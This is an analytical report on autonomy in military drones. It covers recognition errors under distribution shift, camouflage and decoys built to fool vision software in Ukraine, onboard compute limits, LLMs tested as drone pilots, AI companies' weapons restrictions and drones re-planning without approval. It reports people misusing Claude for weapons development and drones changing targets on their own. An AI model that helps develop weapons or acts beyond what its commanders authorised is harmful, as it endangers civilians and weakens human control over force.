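The hypothetical recogniser had fixed error rates, but real ones make more errors when the scene differs from the images they were trained on. Engineers call this difference *distribution shift*. Snow can hide a vehicle's markings and outline. A camera directly overhead records the roof but not the sides. A damaged tank may have lost its turret, and the recogniser may have no label for a vehicle that entered service last month.

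In Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (December 2021), Major General Daniel Simpson described a well-known early case from the US Air Force. An experimental recogniser performed well on data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slanting angle. When testers gave it data from a different sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right about 25 per cent of the time, although its confidence scores implied 90 per cent. Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm. A stricter confidence threshold would probably not have helped, because the wrong answers also had high confidence scores.

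Newer tests have found the same weakness in much better networks than the experimental program the Air Force tested five years ago. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) examined software that recognises vehicles in radar images, which sensors can collect at night and through cloud. The main data set covers 40 models of civilian cars, vans, trucks and special vehicles. Shaya trained a modern network on images from two plain scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and tested it on images from a factory area, a town and a wood. He also blanked out parts of the images to find out what the network relied on.

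| What the image showed | Correct, in the training scenes | Correct, in new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| **Vehicle and background** | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| **Background only** | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| **Vehicle only** | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| **Random guessing** | 2.5% | 2.5% |

In the second row, a network could still name the vehicle three times out of four after it was removed from the image, because particular vehicles tended to appear against particular patches of ground. Relying on the background made the network less accurate in a new place, where hiding the background improved its accuracy by 8 points. Shaya found the same shortcut in an older dataset of ten military vehicles, on which networks score about 99 per cent. A high score on familiar ground is therefore poor evidence that software recognises vehicles at all.

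SARATR-X, a larger, specialised model first trained on about 180,000 radar images, still got only 16.8 per cent right in the new scenes. Earlier networks tested on the same split scored between 13 and 34 per cent, so the low result was not unique to Shaya's network.

His second experiment closely resembles the Air Force case. He trained networks on radar images taken from one or several downward angles and tested them at others, always with the same amount of training data. Accuracy averaged 57 per cent when the nearest trained angle was 15 degrees away, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help, so a recogniser that works from every side needs many more images, which are hardest to get for an enemy's newest equipment.

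Giving a recogniser better training data on common vehicles can make it worse at identifying the rest. At a 45-degree gap, networks got 22.4 per cent right when no vehicle had training images from the test angle. When most of the other vehicles did have such images, accuracy on those without them fell to 9 per cent, because the network mostly misidentified them as vehicles with better training data.

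These figures overstate the problem for some uses. Telling 40 civilian models apart is harder than telling a tank from a van, and a developer with extensive wartime footage would train on more than two plain scenes. Still, the fall from 97 to 23 per cent is large enough that the direction of the result is hard to dismiss.

Ordinary cameras have similar trouble with camouflage. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026), Stein, Eker and colleagues at the Dutch defence institute TNO and Radboud University trained a detector on 15 types of military vehicle, with only 24 uncamouflaged images of each. Its performance dropped substantially on real photographs of vehicles under branches, nets and *multispectral* covers, which hide a vehicle from several kinds of sensor. The team then used image-generating AI to add artificial camouflage to the training images. On a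 standard score out of 100, this recovered 20.1 points for foliage and 14.4 for netting, but only 4.4 for multispectral covers, even after the team had tuned the image generator on real examples.

These large gains from cheap data suggest that a developer who knows what the camouflage will look like can prepare for much of it. Such preparation helps less against a disguise that nobody has thought of yet. Stein and colleagues also point out that the vehicles in their close-up pictures were mostly still easy to see, but telling one type from another was hard. Their camouflage tests included the Russian T-90 tank alongside the German Leopard 2 and the American M1A2, so in some wars confusing them could mean attacking one's own side.

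### Camouflage and decoys in Ukraine

CSIS says in its summary that AI software "counters decoys and camouflage", which can deceive the human eye. But it later lists inflatable tanks, false artillery positions and camouflage among the main obstacles to target recognition, because they confuse both algorithms and operators. Both claims can be true at different times. Software can learn to reject a decoy once developers have enough pictures of it, but it may fail again when the enemy changes the design. CSIS says that the models need continual retraining on new battlefield data.

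Ukraine's Defence Ministry claimed in 2026 that its software can tell real equipment from decoys by shape, surface texture and heat, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (2026). The principle is sound, since an inflatable launcher may have the right outline but lack the warmth of a recently used engine. However, the ministry gave no error rates. A real truck that has stood overnight is also cold, so software that requires a heat signature will reject more genuine targets as well as more decoys. At a kilometre or more, a small camera may not resolve surface texture at all.

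People who make the equipment sound less sure. Matviyuk said that "Automatic targeting allows us to capture less than half of the targets", and blamed camouflage. He sells semi-autonomous drones, so he has no obvious motive to understate what they can do. In March 2025 an interviewee in GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* had gone further, saying that mistakes and false positives were still "way too high" for full autonomy.

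UNITED24 Media reported in 2026 that some filmed Russian strikes, which Russia presented as successes, had hit inflatable decoys of Soviet-era weapons. This is good evidence that decoys still work, but weaker evidence about recognition software, because a human pilot may have picked the targets.

The newest disguise is meant to fool software. In June 2026 Russian supply trucks began to appear with bold black-and-white stripes, like the "dazzle" paint on ships in the First World War. The stripes make a truck easier for people to spot. But software may fail to identify it because its training data is unlikely to include striped trucks, Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas, explains in *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory, 2026). Russia seems to have used the idea before, when it laid tyres on the wings of parked bombers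 in 2023. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that many computer vision models have difficulty identifying a plane with tyres on top.

Humphreys told RFE/RL that developers would have to retrain a recogniser on thousands of images of striped trucks, and that Russia could then change the pattern. A truck with swirls instead of stripes had already appeared. How quickly developers can respond to a new pattern depends on how quickly they can collect pictures of it. Collecting data can take longer than painting a truck. The Ukrainian team behind Zvook, a network of microphones that identifies aircraft by their sound, told CSIS that it needs about a week to gather enough recordings of a new type.

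Retraining a recogniser to accept trucks in any colour or pattern also means it can no longer use paint to distinguish an army truck from a civilian one. De Cubber said that software trained on military buses should not extend the label to school buses. A broader recogniser is harder to fool with paint but more likely to flag civilian vehicles. Better sensors and more data can reduce both errors, but a developer under pressure to hit disguised trucks has a reason to accept more false identifications of civilian vehicles.

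Brave1, a Ukrainian government programme for defence technology, replied that Russia keeps testing new camouflage and Ukraine keeps adapting. Its spokesman said a human always authorises the strike. If so, an operator can reject a wrong label, as long as the link works and the picture is clear. Bondar believes the V2U selects targets with nobody watching, in which case no operator can correct its mistakes.

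### What a correct label leaves out

Perfect object recognition would not be enough to determine which targets a drone may lawfully attack. The laws of war depend partly on what people are doing and what they intend, which a label such as "soldier" or "truck" does not describe.

Surrender is the clearest case, because a soldier who gives up is protected from that moment, although the uniform and perhaps the rifle on the ground look the same as before. In 1991, Iraqi soldiers waved bedsheets at a Pioneer drone to surrender, and its operator understood the signal. Software could learn to recognise white cloth and raised hands, but people also surrender by dropping a weapon, walking in a direction that a drone indicates or lying still. Some soldiers pretend to surrender, which is a war crime, so someone has to judge intent from very little evidence.

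Wounded soldiers are also protected from attack if they can no longer fight and do not try to. Seen from the air, a man lying in a ditch could be dead, wounded, asleep or taking aim. A heat camera might show that he is alive, but not whether he is wounded.

Civilian objects are difficult for a different reason, because a building or vehicle can gain or lose its protection depending on how people use it. A van becomes a lawful target if soldiers use it to carry ammunition, and stops being one if they abandon it to a family. ZIR, a Ukrainian recognition kit that CSIS describes, has separate labels for civilian cars, minivans, trucks and several kinds of military equipment. Separate labels are better than a single one, but both armies drive civilian cars, so the label alone can't establish whether a car is a lawful target. The clearest example of the problem is the Zaporizhzhia strike, in which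 the drone's probable target was a propane tank at a city petrol station. Such a tank is normally a civilian object, and recognising it more accurately would only have made the attack more efficient.

Some research does not try to distinguish military targets from civilian ones. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) tested ready-made models on military scenes with just two labels, "person" and "vehicle". The "vehicle" label covered both buses and tanks so that the study could include models trained on civilian pictures. This is a sensible way to measure detection, but a high score would not show whether a drone could tell a bus from a troop carrier.

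A drone must also distinguish friendly forces from enemy ones. Russia and Ukraine both use Soviet-designed tanks, and each has captured vehicles from the other, so correctly identifying a tank as a T-72 does not show which side it belongs to. To tell the sides apart, armies rely on painted markings, radio signals and knowledge of where their own units are, all of which can be missing or out of date when a drone has lost its link.

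Finally, an attack on a lawful target can still be unlawful. Someone must weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, which depends on facts the image does not show, such as who is in the cellar next door and how much the tank matters that day. A commander can leave fewer of these judgements to the software by setting limits beforehand, such as restricting attacks to an area that people have good reason to believe contains only enemy armour. That belief must still be true when the drone arrives.

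### Whether people do any better

Defenders of autonomy can fairly reply that people make all of these mistakes too. Drone operators are tired and frightened, and they work from grainy video that CSIS says may arrive two or three seconds late.

The worst recent misidentification involved a Tomahawk missile, not an autonomous drone. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, the missile hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed at least 168 people. The school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guards naval base and had once been inside its perimeter. Air Force Times reported that former military officials blamed people, not AI, because nobody had updated old data in Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting system. Noema's *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* also criticises the people who approved the strike because nobody took the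 time to check recent satellite images, and blames the Air Force's obsession with speed.

Minab is evidence that a person's approval is not enough to prevent such mistakes, but a recogniser might not have prevented this one either. Satellite images showed a new wall between the school and the base, which software might have flagged. But a classifier that examines only images would not have used the school's website or social media activity.

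Direct comparisons of human and machine recognition are scarce. Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly roughly 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. The analysts did better overall, but the figures are two years old, and analysts at desks have more time than a drone operator. The published summary gives no human score for bad weather, when people presumably do worse too. If their accuracy fell to 25 per cent, Maven could be the better choice in those conditions.

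To find out whether software recognises targets as well as people do, testers would have to show both the same scenes under the same conditions. The footage should come from real drones, with the delay and poor picture that operators get. It should show places, seasons and vehicles that are absent from the training data, along with new camouflage, decoys, civilians, and soldiers who are surrendering or wounded. Targets should be as rare as they are where the drone would fly. Some operators should be rested and others at the end of a long shift. Both the operators and the software should be allowed to answer "cannot tell".

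A single accuracy figure would give a missed tank and an attack on an ambulance the same weight, although the attack is worse. A fairer method is to adjust the software's threshold until it misses as many targets as people do, then compare how often each would have attacked something protected. Testers should also try people and software together, though the result would depend on how readily people trust the software's advice.

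If the software attacked fewer protected people and objects than tired operators did, including in unfamiliar places, the argument that machines cannot tell targets apart would be much weaker. If it did better only in familiar places, that would support using it only in areas that people had recently surveyed. In either case, the testers would need to check whether the errors cluster, because many drones running the same software can all make the same mistake within hours, while tired operators make different ones.

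## How much decision-making fits on board a drone

Target recognition software can label a truck, but it cannot work out why the truck has stopped beside a clinic, or whether the drone should search somewhere else. These questions belong to the orient and decide stages and take context to answer. General-purpose AI can weigh some of that context, especially vision-language models, which take in images and text and reply in words. But the best of these models run in data centres. A drone that has lost its link can use only a model that fits in its onboard computer's memory, runs on the power available and produces an answer in time.

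### Memory, speed and power

A language model consists mostly of its weights, also called parameters, and produces its answer one word-piece at a time. The computer usually has to read every parameter from memory for each piece, so memory speed limits how fast the model can answer.

For example, a model with 30 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits (half a byte) each, fills 15 GB. If the memory delivers 200 GB per second, the computer can produce about 13 word-pieces a second, reading the whole model once for each. An answer of 40 pieces, roughly the length of a short order, takes 3 seconds, during which a drone travelling at 25 m/s covers 75 m. The table applies the same assumptions to a smaller and a larger model.

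| Parameters | Memory needed | Word-pieces per second | Time for a 40-piece answer | Distance flown at 25 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2 billion** | 1 GB | 200 | 0.2 s | 5 m |
| **30 billion** | 15 GB | 13 | 3 s | 75 m |
| **1 trillion** | 500 GB | 0.4 | 100 s | 2,500 m |

No small drone could hold the largest model. The times are lower limits, because the computer has to process the camera image and the instructions before it produces the first piece. Rounding the numbers to 4 bits saves memory but loses some accuracy. At 16 bits, a more usual precision for training, the middle model would fill 60 GB.

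Some models read only part of their parameters to produce each word-piece. If the 30-billion-parameter model read a tenth of them, the answer would take 0.3 seconds, but the drone would still need 15 GB of memory. Memory and speed are separate limits, so an advance in one may do little for the other.

The computer also drains the battery. In another illustrative example, a quadcopter with a 100 watt-hour battery that uses 200 watts to hover can stay up for 30 minutes. A computer drawing 40 watts would cut that to 25 minutes, and its weight and cooling would cut it further. On a large aircraft with an engine, 40 watts makes almost no difference.

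Heat makes response times uneven as well as slow. *Computing on the Fly* (Butler, Stewart and colleagues, 2026), a Computing Research Association report on civilian drones, warns that chips change speed when they are hot or saving power, causing irregular delays just when a drone can least tolerate them. Designers therefore have to plan for the slowest response, which an average can hide.

These limits already affect ordinary recognition software. The best object detectors for small devices perform roughly 30 per cent worse than laboratory versions, according to *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026). Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer now at GovAI, finds the problem worse for reasoning models, which take far longer to make a decision than combat would allow.

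### Computing somewhere else

A drone can avoid carrying a large model by sending its images to a computer on a nearby vehicle or in a data centre. The AI a device can run itself will often be inferior, but remote computing cannot always replace it, according to *Onboard AI Constraints and Limitations* from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Sending data away can reduce speed, reliability and security.

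Running the model remotely adds a delay that depends on the link. A compressed image of 100 kilobytes takes 0.8 seconds to cross a link that carries one megabit per second, and the model can't start until the image arrives. Steckler reports that units in Ukraine have lowered the resolution of the images their drones transmit to avoid detection. A remote model would receive the same low-resolution images, whereas an onboard model gets the camera's full output.

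Some drones in Ukraine are an exception because they trail fibre-optic cables, which radio jamming does not affect. Such a drone could in principle use a large model at the other end of the cable instead of carrying one on board, but only within the cable's reach and while the cable stays intact.

Designers can also split the work by how long each decision can wait. A drone flying towards a tree must react within a fraction of a second, which a very small network can do. The controller on Delft's racing drone, for example, issued motor commands 500 times a second. Choosing which valley to search next can wait seconds or minutes, so a large remote model could do that whenever the link worked. Between contacts, the drone would follow its last order. This arrangement fails when that order goes out of date and nothing on board can issue a new one.

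### Large and small models as pilots

In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) at the South Korean company NAVER Cloud measured the trade-off by giving ten models sole charge of a drone's decisions. At each step, the model received a camera image and an instruction such as "go to the white car", then chose to fly towards a point, turn, stop and think, or declare that it had arrived.

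In simulation, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash did best, succeeding in 64 per cent of runs. But it took 3.5 seconds per step, and faster models followed moving targets better. The smallest models almost never succeeded, partly because they did not declare arrival after reaching the target. Park and colleagues retrained one of them, a 2-billion-parameter model from the chipmaker Nvidia, on about 13,000 examples of drone actions mixed with other data. Its success rate rose from zero to 31 per cent.

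The team then flew each of five models 20 times on small indoor drones. Four are shown below; the fifth, Nvidia's model before retraining, never succeeded. The times per step come from the simulation.

| Model | Time per step | Still targets | Moving targets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nvidia 2B, retrained** | 0.6 s | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 11 of 20 |
| **Gemini 3.7 Flash** | 3.5 s | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 9 of 20 |
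| **Claude Opus 5** | 2.9 s | 4 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 6 of 20 |
| **Qwen3.5-9B** | 1.4 s | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 2 of 20 |

The retrained model led by only two flights overall, which could easily be chance. The difference on moving targets is more convincing, especially because those targets moved at just 0.15 m/s, about a tenth of walking pace.

Gemini failed against such slow targets largely because the drone flew a short step, then waited for the next decision. Close to the target, a step covered at most 0.9 m and took 1.5 seconds. With a 3.5-second wait after each step, the drone averaged 0.18 m/s, barely faster than its target, and the radio link added more delay. With a 0.6-second wait, it could average 0.43 m/s. A drone that kept moving under simple tracking software while the large model worked would probably have done much better, so the experiment overstates how much a slow model would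 impair a well-designed system.

It may also overstate the speed of the small model on a real drone. Park and colleagues timed it on a data-centre processor, and the test drones sent their video to a computer elsewhere. They note that the model would fit in the memory of the Orin NX, a version of Nvidia's Jetson Orin. But the Orin NX reads its memory at about 100 GB per second, roughly an eighth of the data-centre processor's rate. At 16 bits per parameter, the model takes up 4 GB, so an answer of 30 word-pieces would take at least 1.2 seconds. Compressing the model to 4 bits per parameter could cut that to 0.3 seconds, with some loss of accuracy.

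In another set of tests, a "commander" model gave written orders to four simulated drones, each with its own pilot model. In the hardest task, the drones had to find and read three numbers, and the commander had to add them and send a drone down the corridor marked with the sum. Gemini and Claude each succeeded in eight of ten attempts. Across all three levels of difficulty, the Nvidia model succeeded in ten of 30 attempts before it was retrained and in one of 30 afterwards. Park and colleagues conclude that the data taught it to fly but not to command.

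Of the models used as commander, the most relevant to a well-equipped drone was Qwen3.5-27B, an open Chinese model that would need about 13.5 GB of memory at 4 bits per weight. It succeeded in 16 of 30 attempts but failed all ten of the hardest, which suggests that a model of this size can divide up simple work but can't yet gather scattered facts and reason from them. The pilots it commanded ran on a remote Google model, so even this result does not describe a system that would keep working under jamming.

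### GovAI's forecast

GovAI bases its finding that models do not yet match human drone operators on the same trade-off between small, fast models and large, slow ones. It adds that large models can make complex decisions that depend on context, but have not been shown to do so reliably in varied conditions.

A fair comparison of speed should include the operator's delays. CSIS says an operator's video may arrive two or three seconds late in Ukraine, so an onboard model that takes three seconds is not obviously slower. Humans have a clearer advantage in judgement and in being able to keep steering while thinking about something else.

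GovAI expects the most sophisticated autonomy to appear first in drones that use remote computers and in small numbers of large, expensive aircraft, while cheap, mass-produced drones have narrower abilities. It estimates that models equal to today's best will not fit on most drones for at least one to three years. GovAI assumes that the limits of drone hardware stay as they are. It then extrapolates from the trend of developers getting the same ability from ever smaller models to estimate when such a model will need little enough memory.

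Such a forecast depends heavily on how fast the memory needed for a given ability falls. Suppose, using invented figures, that one of today's best models needs 500 GB and a drone can hold 15 GB. The model has to shrink by a factor of 33, or about five halvings. This takes 20 months if developers halve the memory every four months, but 35 months if each halving takes seven.

GovAI assumes no improvement in hardware, so better hardware would bring the date forward. Several things could delay it. The trend might slow as the easy efficiency gains run out. Small models might also match large ones on the tests researchers use to track progress while storing much less information about rare situations, which matter a great deal in war. Companies might never release suitable small models, or armed forces might not want to put expensive computers on drones they expect to lose.

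A small model can also make up for its size by reasoning at length before it answers. If it needs 2,000 word-pieces to match a larger model, it will take about two and a half minutes to answer at 13 word-pieces a second. Such a model would fit on the drone and meet GovAI's condition, but it would be too slow for most decisions in flight. GovAI treats fitting on a drone as only a first step, since fighting effectively will also require faster responses and better performance on drone tasks.

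### Whether speed was the real limit

Will Ashford-Brown of Heligan Strategic Insights, a British consultancy, argues that the difficulty has been running AI fast enough without a remote server, and that better onboard computers will solve it. "The constraint on autonomy has not been AI capability," Ashford-Brown wrote in a report that the news site DroneXL covered in June 2026. DroneXL found this the strongest part of the report, but pointed out that Heligan sells advice on autonomous systems. Goncharuk (2025), in *Chasing True AI Autonomy*, likewise urges Western forces to build machines that perceive, decide and act without a communications link.

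Ashford-Brown's claim fits terminal guidance well. Steering towards a target that a person has chosen requires little intelligence, and Steckler reports that the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells modules that do it for about $300 per drone. CSIS found that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from roughly 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. The software became useful almost as soon as it could run on a drone at low cost.

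The claim is much weaker for drones that have to interpret a scene and decide what to do. The best model in the simulations of Park and colleagues failed in over a third of runs, even though the targets were motionless or very slow and no enemy was trying to deceive it. Gemini ran in a data centre and still failed one in five searches for a motionless object on the real drone. Speed and ability are also hard to separate in practice, because developers usually make a model faster by making it smaller.

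A simple experiment could separate them. Researchers could pause the simulator while the model computes, so that computing causes no delay, and compare the results with ordinary runs. If large models then succeeded nearly always, including in smoke, among decoys and in unfamiliar places, Ashford-Brown would be right that faster onboard computing was the main thing missing. If they still failed often, faster chips would do little to prevent those failures.

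### Large models that stay on the ground

A large model can also help write a drone's software before take-off, so the drone benefits without carrying the model or contacting it. Josh Holder, an aerospace engineer, tested models in early 2026 on tasks such as estimating a simulated drone's position and designing its controller. The success rate of Anthropic's Claude models rose from about 20 to 60 per cent in three months. Holder expects most drones to keep using simple control methods, with AI writing more of the code.

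Anthropic's *Project Pilot* describes a harder test by Andon Labs, in which models had to write software for a drone to find and follow a person in an office. People working with coding tools set a baseline for the five parts of the job. The best of 15 models, Claude Fable 5, matched it on four parts, but on average on only three. When it controlled a real drone, it misidentified a wall as a doorway and flew into it. The tests involved slow flight in one office, so they show little about combat.

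Software written in advance, whether by a person or a model, responds quickly and needs little memory, but it can handle only the situations its author anticipated. It can therefore make a drone more independent sooner than GovAI's forecast might suggest, but without the adaptability that makes a large onboard model attractive.

Armed forces can also run large models on the ground to choose targets, so the drone only has to fly. Steckler cites a US official who said that computer vision had raised the number of targets the military could process from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude to the Maven targeting system raised it to 5,000. A drone sent to one of those targets might have very little autonomy.

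### Company restrictions and open models

Some of the leading AI companies refuse to let their models run on drones. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) allows the Pentagon to use its models for classified work only through the cloud. OpenAI says this rules out powering fully autonomous weapons, which "would require edge deployment", meaning running the model on the device itself.

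That is largely true of a drone that has to work under jamming. It is less true of a drone that keeps its link, since Park and colleagues steered real drones with models running in the cloud. The contract's ban on the models independently directing autonomous weapons also applies only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, and current policy does not require a person to approve every attack. Much therefore depends on OpenAI's other safeguards, including automated filters and monitoring by its own staff.

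Anthropic refused to drop its ban on using Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, saying that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position (Engadget, *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*). The Pentagon, which wanted to be free to make any lawful use of the model, labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. A federal judge, Rita Lin, ruled in the company's favour (Open Magazine, *The Claude War*). But on 25 September 2026 an appeals court in Washington upheld the label, which bars the company from military contracts (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). One judge dissented, and Anthropic was considering its next step (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026).

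For now the dispute has little effect on what drones can carry, because these companies' best models would not fit on board anyway. Restrictions on using the models to write software matter sooner. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) explains that the company added filters to block requests for help developing weapons after finding that people had misused Claude for this purpose. The company concedes that the filters will be imperfect, since much of the engineering also has civilian uses. GovAI complains that restrictions of this kind obstruct American defence firms too.

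Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, no company can filter what they do with it. They can run it without a connection and retrain it on their own footage. Bondar found that Russian developers were building on the open models Llama (American), Mistral (French), and Qwen and DeepSeek (both Chinese). American chip controls have not stopped them either. Steckler notes that Nvidia's Jetson computers reach Russia through grey-market suppliers.

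Open models still lag behind closed ones on difficult work. In Anthropic's simulated tests of guidance software, code written by Claude Opus 5 hit its target in 20 per cent of launches, against 1.6 per cent for code by Kimi K3, an open Chinese model. Kimi's navigation software worked well with genuine satellite signals but ended more than 100 m off course when the signals were jammed or faked. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial interest in this comparison, but it warns that the gap will close.

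GovAI fears a choice between Chinese open models and weaker American ones, which is a more serious problem for some jobs than for others. In Park and colleagues' real flights, the most successful pilot was built from an open American model with 2 billion parameters, so a US developer who needs a fast, narrow pilot already has something to build on. The choice is harder for a developer who wants a drone to weigh context on its own, because that takes a larger model, and the best open ones are Chinese.

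## What happens when a drone may change its own plan

A drone gains little from a model that can weigh context if it must stop and wait whenever its plan fails. Assertiveness, the third of Marra and McNeil's measures, is how far a drone may and can change its plan without human approval. A more assertive drone can get past a blocked route when nobody can respond, but it can also do something its commander would have forbidden.

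### From asking for help to changing the mission

A change of plan can affect the means or the ends. A drone that follows the river to a village because smoke fills the valley has changed its means, while one that photographs a different village has changed its ends. The five-step ladder below uses the example of a drone sent to attack one particular fuel truck.

| Step | What the drone does when its plan fails | What people still fix |
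|---|---|---|
| **Stop and ask** | Holds its position or lands, and waits for the operator | Everything |
| **Choose from a list** | Takes a second route that planners loaded before launch | The target and every possible route |
| **Re-plan the route** | Works out a route that nobody has drawn | The target and the permitted area |
| **Choose among targets** | Finds that the truck has gone and selects another | The kind of target and the permitted area |
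| **Alter the objective** | Finds no trucks and attacks a depot instead | At most a general purpose |

The first three steps keep the drone's goal the same, and the last one changes it. Choosing among targets, the fourth step, can change the goal or only the means, depending on the order. If the order was to destroy a particular truck, attacking a different one serves a new goal. If the order was to stop fuel reaching the front, attacking a different truck is another way to achieve the same goal. A commander can therefore give a drone more freedom just by wording the order more broadly. In the Swedish test of January 2026, the drone that ranked possible targets within limits set by people was on the fourth step.

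Each step describes a single decision, so a drone may re-plan its route freely but still need approval before it attacks, as in BAE's permission model.

To change its plan, a drone needs both ability and authority. Its ability comes from sensors and software, which take time to improve, while a commander can widen or withdraw its authority minutes before launch. However, software will do anything it is able to do unless someone has blocked it. A soldier whose orders don't mention a hospital will probably ask before driving through its grounds, but a route planner will send the drone across them unless someone has marked them as forbidden. An upgrade to a drone's abilities can therefore also give it authority that nobody intended.

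### Hal lowers the bar

Marra and McNeil use their robot Hal to connect assertiveness with risk. Hal normally considers only actions with at least a 90 per cent chance of success. It reaches a boulder that it can pass only by jumping. The jump has an 80 per cent chance of success, and failure means a crash that damages Hal or its surroundings. An unassertive Hal stops, retreats or calls for help. A more assertive Hal lowers its threshold for this one decision and jumps.

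A mission usually has many steps, though, and the chances of independent steps multiply.

| Five steps in a row | Chance that all five succeed |
|---|---|
| **All at 90%** | 0.9⁵ = 59% |
| **Four at 90%, one at 80%** | 0.9⁴ × 0.8 = 52% |
| **All at 80%** | 0.8⁵ = 33% |

Lowering the threshold at one step reduces the chance of completing all five by 7 percentage points, while lowering it at every step reduces that chance by 26. A machine that lowers its threshold whenever it is stuck will do so most often in difficult surroundings, where its estimates are also least reliable. Even the usual threshold is less strict than it sounds, because Hal would need about a 98 per cent chance of success at each step to have a 90 per cent chance of completing all five.

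*Planning for Mission Efficiency, Robustness, and Resilience for Unmanned Autonomous Systems*, by Gaiewski, Vecherin and colleagues (2026), shows the same effect in a simulated survey flight, where a drone had to visit nine viewpoints and return. Every leg had at least a 98 per cent chance of success except those to and from one dangerous viewpoint, which had about 86 per cent each. Together, these risks left the drone with a 71 per cent chance of completing the whole tour.

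Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the steps fail independently. If all five of Hal's jumps depend on the same faulty measurement of its weight, they will tend to succeed or fail together. That raises the chance of a perfect run above 33 per cent, but a fleet of identical robots could all fail on the same day. The percentages are also Hal's own estimates, which could be wrong. The Air Force recogniser that implied 90 per cent confidence but was right only 25 per cent of the time would have passed Hal's stricter test.

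Whether Hal should jump depends on how bad a crash would be. Let *V* be the benefit of getting past the boulder instead of stopping, and *L* the loss from a crash. With an 80 per cent chance of success, jumping is better on average if 0.8 × *V* is greater than 0.2 × *L*, which means that *L* must be less than four times *V*. At 90 per cent, *L* can be up to nine times *V*. Lowering the threshold from 90 to 80 per cent therefore makes sense if getting past has become a little over twice as valuable. That might be the case if an injured person is waiting down the road and there is no other way to reach them, but not if Hal could wait an hour for its operator with little harm.

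### Who bears the cost of a failed step

That calculation adds up gains and losses as though they all fell on the same person. But Hal's 20 per cent covers damage to both the robot and its surroundings. An army that loses a cheap drone loses its own property, but a family whose roof is hit by the drone never accepted the risk and may gain nothing from the mission.

Some planning software counts only the drone owner's losses. In *Sequential Path Planning with a Multi-Vehicle Team Through Uncertain Risk Regions* (2026), Wolek, Maity and colleagues, several of them at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, simulate cheap drones crossing an area one at a time. The area contains eight hidden zones that can disable them. Each loss helps the software estimate where a zone is, so later drones can avoid it. The software accepts a route once a drone has completed it and the estimated chance of survival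 is at least 95 per cent.

In the example, 12 drones failed before the thirteenth got through, and the software lost one more while shortening the route by 7 per cent. The 95 per cent applies to the accepted route, but 13 of the 16 drones sent out never arrived. Those losses might be acceptable over an empty desert, but over a town each lost drone could fall on somebody, and the calculation does not account for that.

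*PRREACH* (Fronda, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) uses public map data to estimate what a hazard would lead to on the ground, then changes the drone's controls as little as possible to keep the risk below an accepted threshold. This reduced risk by up to 24 per cent when applied before a flight and by up to 53 per cent when applied during one. Somebody still has to choose the threshold, and in a war the people under the flight path are unlikely to have a say.

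### Planning under a limit on risk

Engineers can cap the probability of failure over a whole mission, instead of setting a threshold for each step, and have software find the best plan under that cap. They call the cap a *chance constraint*. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) uses the example of a racing car that must finish as fast as possible with less than a 0.1 per cent chance of hitting a wall. The planner can divide that risk unevenly along the route, so the car might pass close to the wall at a corner, where that saves time, and keep well away from it elsewhere.

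*Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) shows that a vehicle that keeps re-planning can exceed a cap on total risk even when no single plan does. Suppose a mission has 100 steps and a total risk allowance of 1 per cent. The software plans ten steps ahead, so its designers allow each plan a tenth of the total, or 0.1 per cent. But a plan can use its whole allowance on the first step. After that step, the software makes a new plan with a new allowance, which it can also use at once. Over 100 steps the risk can reach about 10 per cent, ten times the intended limit.

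Their solution is a risk budget for the whole mission. Each action uses some of the budget, and if too little remains for another plan, the vehicle makes an emergency stop. With such a budget, Hal could jump one boulder at 80 per cent only if enough of the budget remained, and would have to be more careful afterwards.

Risk caps can also make a vehicle too cautious. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment for Chance-Constrained Collision Avoidance in Uncertain Dynamic Environments* (Mustafa, de Groot and colleagues, 2023) points out that planners can stay far below the risk they are allowed. Its method runs several planners at once with different caps, estimates the risk of each plan, and picks the least cautious one under the limit. Gaiewski and colleagues warn that too strict a tolerance may leave no workable plan.

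Freedom to re-plan can reduce risk. *PRO-SPECT* (2026) describes software that plans for teams of drones and ground vehicles. In simulations with random travel times, its plans failed less often than the maximum rate the user had set. When the software could also re-plan during the flight, runs rarely failed, because it could end a tour before the danger became serious, whereas a drone with a fixed plan would have flown on.

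All of these methods need a good estimate of where the danger is. When Gaiewski and colleagues altered the risk in each square of their map by up to two percentage points, it took five or six drones instead of four to reach a 99 per cent chance of success. An enemy who moves a weapon overnight could change the real risk by far more.

### Fixed limits and lost links

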